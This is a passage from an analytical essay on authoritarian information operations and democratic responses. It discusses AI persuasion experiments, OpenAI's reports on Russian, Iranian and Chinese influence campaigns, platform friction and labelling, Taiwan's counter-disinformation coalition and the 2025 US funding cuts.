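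AI could make skilled one-to-one persuasion much cheaper. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it by a further 4.6 points.

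The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said, did not improve their results significantly. But when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues paid those canvassers a base rate of £140 an hour, which gives some idea of what an operation could save.

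These participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it, whereas a covert operation has to find people willing to talk and usually conceal its aims from them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, but their experiments do not measure what such operations achieve.

OpenAI's accounts of actual campaigns describe more ordinary uses of AI. On 8 October 2026 the company announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations. The Russian operators ran a fake institute, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the institute recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much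 of what it published was their own work. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge "leaked" documents intended to damage Ukraine's reputation. But they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Iranian network had seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, with more posts after the war with the United States began that year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). In OpenAI's assessment, campaigns that got false stories into established media seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. In their reports, the operators boasted of coverage in news outlets and a response from a member of the European Parliament. Operators reporting to their bosses have reasons to exaggerate,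 and a politician's response does not show that public opinion changed.

Earlier cases that year look similar. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that such groups typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models. ChatGPT refused to help one user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had it edit status reports on a wider effort to suppress dissent, which OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) wanted code to log in to many accounts automatically, and invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.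 In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted another supposed body of experts, the International Burke Institute.

So AI has made some of the work cheaper, including writing, formatting and running many accounts. It has not made a large operation cheap, at least not the Chinese one, and operations still need an outlet or a person that readers trust. The Russians still hired researchers to make their institute credible. This evidence is incomplete, because OpenAI can see what people do with its own models, but not what an operator does with a model downloaded and run privately. The company also has a commercial interest in finding that its product added little. If someone were already using AI for thousands of persuasive private conversations, these reports might well miss it.

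### Democracies as sources

Kalathil relied on an Oxford inventory of seven states that includes India, which Freedom House then rated Free. Israel is on the related list of twelve heavy spenders. Her article also left out what elected leaders do to their own citizens.

Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2024), in *The Weaponization of Information Technologies and Democratic Resilience*, focused on those domestic leaders. They argued that the internet harms democracy most when the governing party is "anti-pluralist", meaning that it rejects the legitimacy of its opponents, tolerates violence against them or wants to curb minority rights. Such a party can use social media to convince its supporters that the opposition is dangerous, and they may then accept unfair elections or restrictions on the opposition's liberties to keep it out of power. In Hungary, for example, groups close to Viktor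 Orbán's party ran influencer campaigns aimed at young people who didn't read its newspapers. In the Philippines, ruling parties hired people to flood comment sections.

Beacham and colleagues found that wider internet use went together with democratic decline across 97 democracies from 1992 to 2021, partly through greater polarisation and especially where anti-pluralists governed. They traced the same process in a case study of India. The finding is an association across countries, and much else changed in those years as internet use grew nearly everywhere. They did not measure foreign operations, so their results can't show that domestic leaders do more damage than Russia or China. The results do show that a country can lose much of its democracy through its own elected politicians. Eady's study also suggests that domestic politicians matter, since American politicians' posts far outnumbered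 Russian ones.

Democratic governments also deceive foreigners. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had run a covert campaign against Chinese Covid-19 vaccines, using fake social media accounts made to look as if they belonged to Filipinos. The campaign was already under way when Kalathil's article appeared. It would have fitted easily into her account of pandemic disinformation if Russia had run it.

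Kalathil's definition leaves out such a campaign because it covers only authoritarian states. She had reasons for this limit besides those states' shared interest in discrediting democracy. China tries to rewrite the internet's technical standards and rules in ways that restrict speech, which she said sets its efforts apart from those of democratic governments. And a Chinese company cannot easily refuse the Party, because the Party is above the law.

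These are good reasons to study authoritarian states as a group, particularly when the subject is censorship on WeChat or pressure on publishers, but they are less useful for studying fake accounts. A Filipino who refused a vaccine because of a fake account posing as a neighbour was no better off if a democracy ran the account. Democracy mattered more afterwards, because journalists could investigate the Pentagon and publish what they found, though Reuters did not publish until 2024, when the worst of the pandemic was over.

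### Are Russia and China converging?

Kalathil thought authoritarian governments were learning from one another and amplifying one another's messages. Her best evidence came from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which found that from November 2019, three of the five outlets that Beijing-linked Twitter accounts retweeted most were funded by the Russian or Iranian governments. People associated with Russian state outlets or pro-Kremlin websites were also among the 100 accounts they retweeted most. She added that China's pandemic messaging had borrowed from the Kremlin's more aggressive style and spread conspiracy theories about where the virus came from.

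The retweets show that Chinese officials found Russian material useful, but they are not evidence of an agreement between Moscow and Beijing, because a diplomat looking for criticism of the United States can find plenty on a Russian channel without one. They also show only Chinese officials repeating Russian material, and Kalathil gave no figures on how often Russian accounts repeated Chinese material. She said only that the pandemic might create more opportunities for collaboration.

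She cited Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer and Paul Charon, who stressed the differences between Russia and China. In a January 2020 article they compared Russia to a hurricane, which is sudden and visibly destructive, and China to climate change, which is slow and pervasive. Kalathil's examples fit this contrast fairly well. Russia's hacked news story in Lithuania was meant to cause immediate trouble, whereas China's work on technical standards and journalism training would take years to produce results. The pandemic conspiracy theories fit less well, since there China acted more in the sudden, visible way the article associated with Russia.

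More evidence of cooperation had appeared by July 2026, when NED published *Testing the Limits*, a collection of essays by Sheives, Cooley and colleagues. According to its overview, partnerships that had been uneasy and mostly diplomatic had become exchanges of significant material support. North Korean troops had fought for Russia against Ukraine, Iran had used Chinese and Russian technology to put down protests, and state media had promoted one another's propaganda to foreign audiences. Kevin Sheives, who wrote the overview, runs the forum that Kalathil used to direct, so he is not an outsider agreeing with her. Only his propaganda example concerns messages, and the overview does not measure how common such cross-promotion is.

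The collection also describes how differently Russia and China operate. Russia has become more aggressive along its European borders, where it interferes in elections with money and cyber tools as well as stories. China has expanded its efforts in Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia, where it uses trade and investment to gain leverage over whoever is in power. Sheives and colleagues also attribute the cancellation of the 2026 RightsCon, a conference on digital rights, to Chinese pressure.

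Kalathil was therefore right that the two governments would help each other more, and Jeangène Vilmer and Charon's contrast still describes how each operates. Neither point implies a joint command. The collection also lists losses for the partnership in Syria, Venezuela, Iran and the Sahel, where Russia's allies have fallen or weakened. According to Sheives, Iran's ability to support insurgencies and spread its ideology has declined severely. Yet its operators were still able to invent seven journalists and publish under their names during a war.

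## Her recommendations and what governments have done since

Kalathil ended her 2020 article in a defence journal with recommendations. She argued that the usual tools of national security do not fit the problem.

Governments have difficulty responding partly because they divide the work among different offices. Foreign policy offices support free expression and independent media abroad, while defence and homeland security offices handle cyber threats. An influence operation can involve both areas, as well as domestic politics. The hack of the Lithuanian news site, for example, was a computer crime and a problem for NATO, but it also altered a news company's page.

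The targets are also mostly outside government. A defence ministry cannot vet a newspaper's contributors or decide which articles a university press sells in China without powers that a democracy should not give it. Governments themselves can give way under pressure. Kalathil cited a *New York Times* report from April 2020 that European Union officials had softened a document on Chinese disinformation, which the officials denied.

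Kalathil called the media, technology companies, universities and cultural bodies the "critical infrastructure" of the information space. The term comes from security policy, where it refers to systems such as power grids. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so governments depend on them to protect it. Kalathil wanted the institutions that produce and carry information to take similar responsibility for protecting the information space, together if possible, even without a formal partnership with government.

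One weakness of the comparison is that an electricity company and its regulator agree on what a failure looks like, while newspapers and universities exist partly to disagree, including with the government. If the label brought legal duties, officials could gain influence over newsrooms. Kalathil proposed no such duties, though she wanted more than "voluntary piecemeal initiatives". She did not explain what would make a reluctant company follow a common plan.

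### The measures and the evidence for them

Under Kalathil's recommendations, platforms would have the most to do. She thought they had to keep removing fake accounts, but she worried that too much emphasis on deleting content would chill speech and help authoritarians. She was more interested in platform design, and took most of her ideas from a plan Karen Kornbluh and Ellen Goodman had written for the German Marshall Fund. They wanted platforms to label sources more clearly by default, let users adjust what the algorithm recommends and make complaints about content traceable. They also wanted small obstacles to sharing, or *friction*, such as a limit on forwarding or a prompt to read an article first.

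Two companies added friction to sharing in 2020. WhatsApp let users send a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time, and soon reported that such messages had fallen by 70%. Twitter said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing a prompt to read them before retweeting. Both figures are the companies' own, and neither separates true material from false. A forwarding limit slows genuine warnings as much as rumours, but it has the advantage that nobody has to judge which messages are true.

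Kornbluh and Goodman thought these changes needed help from government. They wanted legislators to update privacy law to make it harder for propagandists and others to get the personal data used for targeting. They also wanted security agencies to share what they knew about foreign operations with the platforms, and the platforms to share with one another. Kalathil's concern about microtargeting was hypothetical, so the case for privacy law depends mainly on other arguments.

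Her recommendation on labels drew on the British writer Edward Lucas, who had proposed common norms for the information industries, including clear marking of media linked to authoritarian states. She added that platforms might mark posts from governments that ban the same platform at home, such as a Chinese embassy's tweets. *Stronger Together* (Niven 2024) cites an analysis by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that engagement with Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation sources rose by 70% after X, formerly Twitter, removed its state media labels. The analysis compares engagement before and after the removal, and Elon Musk was changing much else at X, so the missing labels may explain only part of the rise. Labels also don't address undeclared influencers like those in the TikTok experiment by Incerti and his colleagues.

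Politicians find media literacy the easiest measure to support, and Kalathil distrusted it for that reason. She thought people turned to it because regulating platforms looked too complicated, and that it left individuals to sort through information themselves. She did praise programmes in Ukraine that teach people to recognise authoritarian disinformation in particular, and wanted others to learn from such pilots before expanding them. Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson (2025) report in *Adaptation and Innovation* that a Carnegie Endowment review of existing studies concluded that the most successful programmes build confidence and a sense of responsibility as well as skills.

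Kalathil thought fact-checking falls short for several reasons. Some of the material in these operations is true but lacks context, so there is nothing to debunk. A fact-check addresses one claim, while a campaign repeats a broad story through many accounts until ordinary users take it up. Corrections rarely spread as far or as fast as the original. People committed to a political story may also reject the correction, which again reflects the demand for disinformation.

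Later research mostly supports her view but finds more value in fact-checking. According to Linzer and colleagues, studies show that fact-checks can correct what people know and reduce the spread of false claims, though they don't change people's broader beliefs. Daniel Moreno, who founded the Mexican news site Animal Político, told them that journalists had spent six years showing that President López Obrador was lying, and that his party then won by a wide margin. Many of those voters may have believed the fact-checkers but liked the president's policies anyway, so the result doesn't show that the fact-checks failed to inform them.

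### The 2018 proposals and what she left open

In her March 2018 testimony to Congress, Kalathil made six proposals, mainly to counter Chinese pressure on institutions. She said researchers should keep exposing the Chinese Communist Party's activities and share good ways of handling them. Democracies should help independent media in countries with few China specialists report on China. Universities should publish their agreements with Confucius Institutes, especially when public money is involved. Scholars, publishers and think tanks should defend academic freedom together, and companies should adopt voluntary industry standards on free expression. She also called on democratic governments to support one another.

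Kalathil wanted joint standards so that Beijing could not pressure institutions one at a time. A publisher that refuses to censor may lose the Chinese market to a rival that agrees. If all the large publishers refuse together, the Chinese government has to choose between accepting their terms and doing without their journals. But such agreements depend on nearly everyone joining, and the better an agreement holds, the more a single defector stands to gain. Springer Nature kept its arrangement in China after Cambridge University Press had given up its own, which suggests that a voluntary standard would be hard to maintain.

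Kalathil did not give costs or say which measures should come first in either the testimony or the article. Her adaptation of the testimony that summer, the Pacific Council's *How to Respond to China’s Authoritarian Challenge* (2018), omits the proposals on exposing Party activities and supporting local media, perhaps only to save space. She also set no test for success. That follows from her admission that nobody could yet measure impact well, but it leaves a government unable to tell whether money spent on literacy classes would do more good in a local newsroom.

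### Taiwan's 2024 coalition

Taiwan has come close to the joint response Kalathil had in mind. Six months before the presidential and legislative elections of January 2024, the research group Doublethink Lab organised a coalition of fact-checkers, investigators, cybersecurity experts and academics. The members mainly shared information, and each kept to its own speciality. The government provided some funding for such work and described the threat in general terms, but left others to act.

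Niven, who leads research at Doublethink Lab, describes two successes. The group used its direct line to Meta, Facebook's owner, to report a network of fake accounts run from Cambodia that was attacking pro-democracy politicians, and Meta took the network down. Members also noticed accounts trying to start a protest in Taiwan against Indian migrant workers, and warned the Taiwanese public while the posts were still confined to small circles. A media partner warned readers in India.

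Other Taiwanese groups worked directly with the public. Users of LINE, the island's most popular messaging app, can forward a suspicious message to a chatbot and receive a fact-check, while the rest of their conversation stays encrypted. On the Cofacts platform, volunteers write the fact-checks and anyone can read or dispute them. Another group, Fake News Cleaner, teaches older people in person. Linzer and colleagues trace much of this to g0v, a movement of volunteer programmers that grew alongside the protests of 2014. A country without such a movement would have to pay for much of this work, and even in Taiwan the fact-checking groups struggle for money.

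Niven gives the coalition some of the credit for China's failure to persuade Taiwanese voters to give up their democracy and sovereignty. But he has no election without a coalition to compare it with, and voters had their own reasons to refuse. The results of Doublethink Lab's poll in the last week of the campaign are less favorable to the coalition. Among people who had changed their vote and were not backing the governing party, the most common reason was a conspiracy theory that official corruption had led to unsafe vaccines. The theory began in Taiwan, and China amplified it. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so it may have cost the party fewer votes than the poll implies. Niven still concluded that reliable information was not reaching the audiences who most needed it, and he deserves credit for publishing a result that reflects badly on his own project.

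The local elections of 28 November 2026 tested these methods again. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed information from China in the first nine months of the year, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). That was an increase of about 48%. Officials also reported nearly 2,700 accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. Many had similar Chinese names with different numbers attached, which suggested that someone had created them in batches.

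Meta removed the accounts but disagreed with Taiwanese officials about their importance. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), Meta said none had posted about the election and most had no followers. Taiwanese officials described accounts that first chatted about fortune-telling, then attacked the government and said they would not vote. They also told Meta that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, most of them attacking the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), and that the videos had drawn 2.35 million interactions. The two versions are hard to reconcile unless Meta meant only the batch-made accounts.

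After the vote, Doublethink Lab supported the officials' view that some accounts were attracting attention. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports the lab's finding that posts from 100 suspected accounts had more than 25 million views, though views measure only reach. The disagreement is a good argument for involving independent researchers, because the government and Meta each have an interest in how serious the problem looks.

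### Can the response damage free speech?

Taiwan also shows why people worry about such campaigns. Chew (2026) reports in *Tackling doubt and distrust* that by 16 November 2026, police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation, and judicial authorities were investigating 193 Taiwanese suspects. The most common offence was smearing candidates and their associates. A fabricated video of a candidate may well deserve an investigation, but voters have to be free to say rude and mistaken things about politicians. When reporters asked whether the material came from China, a senior police official said it was hard to tell because the people behind it hide their location.

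Before adopting its 2023 rules, Taiwan had imposed or proposed broader measures. During the pandemic, many people faced fines or short detentions for false or misleading comments about Covid-19. In 2022 the government proposed a law that would have let officials order warning labels on posts, but dropped it after free speech advocates and the opposition protested. Under the 2023 rules, political advertisements must name their funders. A candidate who appears in a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation) can ask platforms to remove it within two days, but only after police specialists confirm that it is AI-generated.

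Independence is difficult too. One fact-checker told Linzer and colleagues that critics accused their organisation of bias because it had debunked more rumours about the DPP than about other parties, when in fact there were more rumours about the DPP. Doublethink Lab's co-founder, Puma Shen, became a DPP legislator in 2024 and ran for mayor of Taipei in 2026, when many of the suspected Chinese videos attacked him. An opposition voter has an understandable reason to want someone else to check the group's research, although Shen's political career does not make it wrong.

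Joseph Nye agreed in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2018 that democracies should expose covert influence, but he warned that shutting out China's open broadcasting and exchanges would damage the openness that makes democracies attractive.

American critics have been harsher. The Nation's *Our Russia Fixation Is Devolving Into an Assault on Political Discourse* attacked the Alliance for Securing Democracy for a project that tracked Russian propaganda. From the other side of politics, Opportunity Ohio's *The German Marshall Fund Goes Overtly Political* (2022) accused the Alliance of partisanship over a newsletter on election disinformation. Part of this criticism is hard to dismiss, because anyone looking for posts that resemble Russian messages will also find Americans who reached the same opinion on their own.

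Kalathil had answered much of this in her testimony. She warned democracies against "similarly heavy-handed tactics" and said that measures which stirred up xenophobia or restricted pluralism would help the Party portray democracy as hypocritical. Her remedies reflect this concern. Labels add information, friction applies to every post, and publishing a Confucius Institute's contract lets people judge the institute for themselves.

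Sharing information with platforms fits less easily with these safeguards. Jackson (2025), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the US Information Integrity Field*, put the charge of censorship to two experienced practitioners. One of them, Adam Fivenson, formerly of NED, replied that censorship means a government using its power to silence critics, whereas researchers and fact-checkers use their own right to speak. That is a good defence of a group that publishes a report, but a weaker one when a security agency sends a platform a list of accounts and the platform deletes them, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. Kalathil recommended sharing information in this way without saying who should review the lists or how a wrongly accused user could appeal.

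### From the Summit for Democracy to the cuts of 2025

Kalathil soon had a chance to act on some of these ideas at the National Security Council. She set up a new directorate there and oversaw the organisation of the first Summit for Democracy and the development of the first US strategy against corruption, according to the USC Annenberg Center on Communication Leadership and Policy. President Biden held the summit online in December 2021 and invited about 110 governments. His administration's commitments included up to $30 million for a new international fund for independent media, which resembles her 2018 proposal to support local journalists. It is not clear how much of the programme was her idea.

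Much of the American part of this work has since ended. The State Department's disinformation office lost its funding in the annual defence bill, according to a headline listed by the German Marshall Fund in January 2025. A smaller successor closed that April, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused it of censoring Americans. The US Agency for International Development, which was to finance the media fund, also closed in 2025. Jackson wrote that November that the gap was too large for anyone to fill. Fivenson said the United States no longer had a professional community deeply engaged in the problem, and that many journalists abroad had lost their jobs.

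Fivenson called the cuts a natural experiment in what happens when funding disappears. It may be hard to learn from, because many of the people who would have recorded the results have also lost their funding. Some organisations survive in other forms. The Alliance for Securing Democracy agreed to leave the German Marshall Fund and merge with the American branch of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue from January 2026 (ISD, 2025). The National Endowment for Democracy was still publishing in May 2026, when its *Overview Essay for Testing the Limits* (2026) looked back on almost ten years of work on sharp power.

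Platforms have retreated too. In 2020 Kalathil described them as increasingly active against fake accounts and pandemic conspiracy theories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in July that X and Meta had dismantled their trust and safety teams and dismissed scores of fact-checkers. "Dismantled" seems too strong for Meta, whose systems had already disabled many of the Threads accounts before Taiwan reported them. But Meta had also closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow how posts spread, in August 2024. Outsiders now have fewer ways to check what the companies find and miss.

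The European Union has moved in the opposite direction. When Kalathil wrote, platforms had promised under a voluntary EU code to delete fake accounts and report on manipulation, and the commissioner responsible complained that they did too little. The code has since become part of the enforcement of the Digital Services Act, under which platforms can be fined. In November 2025 the European Commission presented its European Democracy Shield, with plans for a network of independent fact-checkers and a centre to coordinate member states' work on foreign interference.

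The EU's diplomatic service has also adopted a definition that fits Kalathil's concern for free speech. It covers behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and does not mention the content of the messages, so officials need not rule on whether an opinion is acceptable, though they must still decide what counts as manipulation. Niven reports that EU money has helped Doublethink Lab build a shared database of such incidents across the Indo-Pacific. Such cooperation may become harder, since Feldstein (2025) found governments putting national technological advantage ahead of working together.

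Kalathil seems to have said little in public about this since 2022. Her author page at the Alliance for Securing Democracy has a biography but no articles. Her views on the 2025 cuts and on whether generative AI changes her recommendations are therefore unknown.
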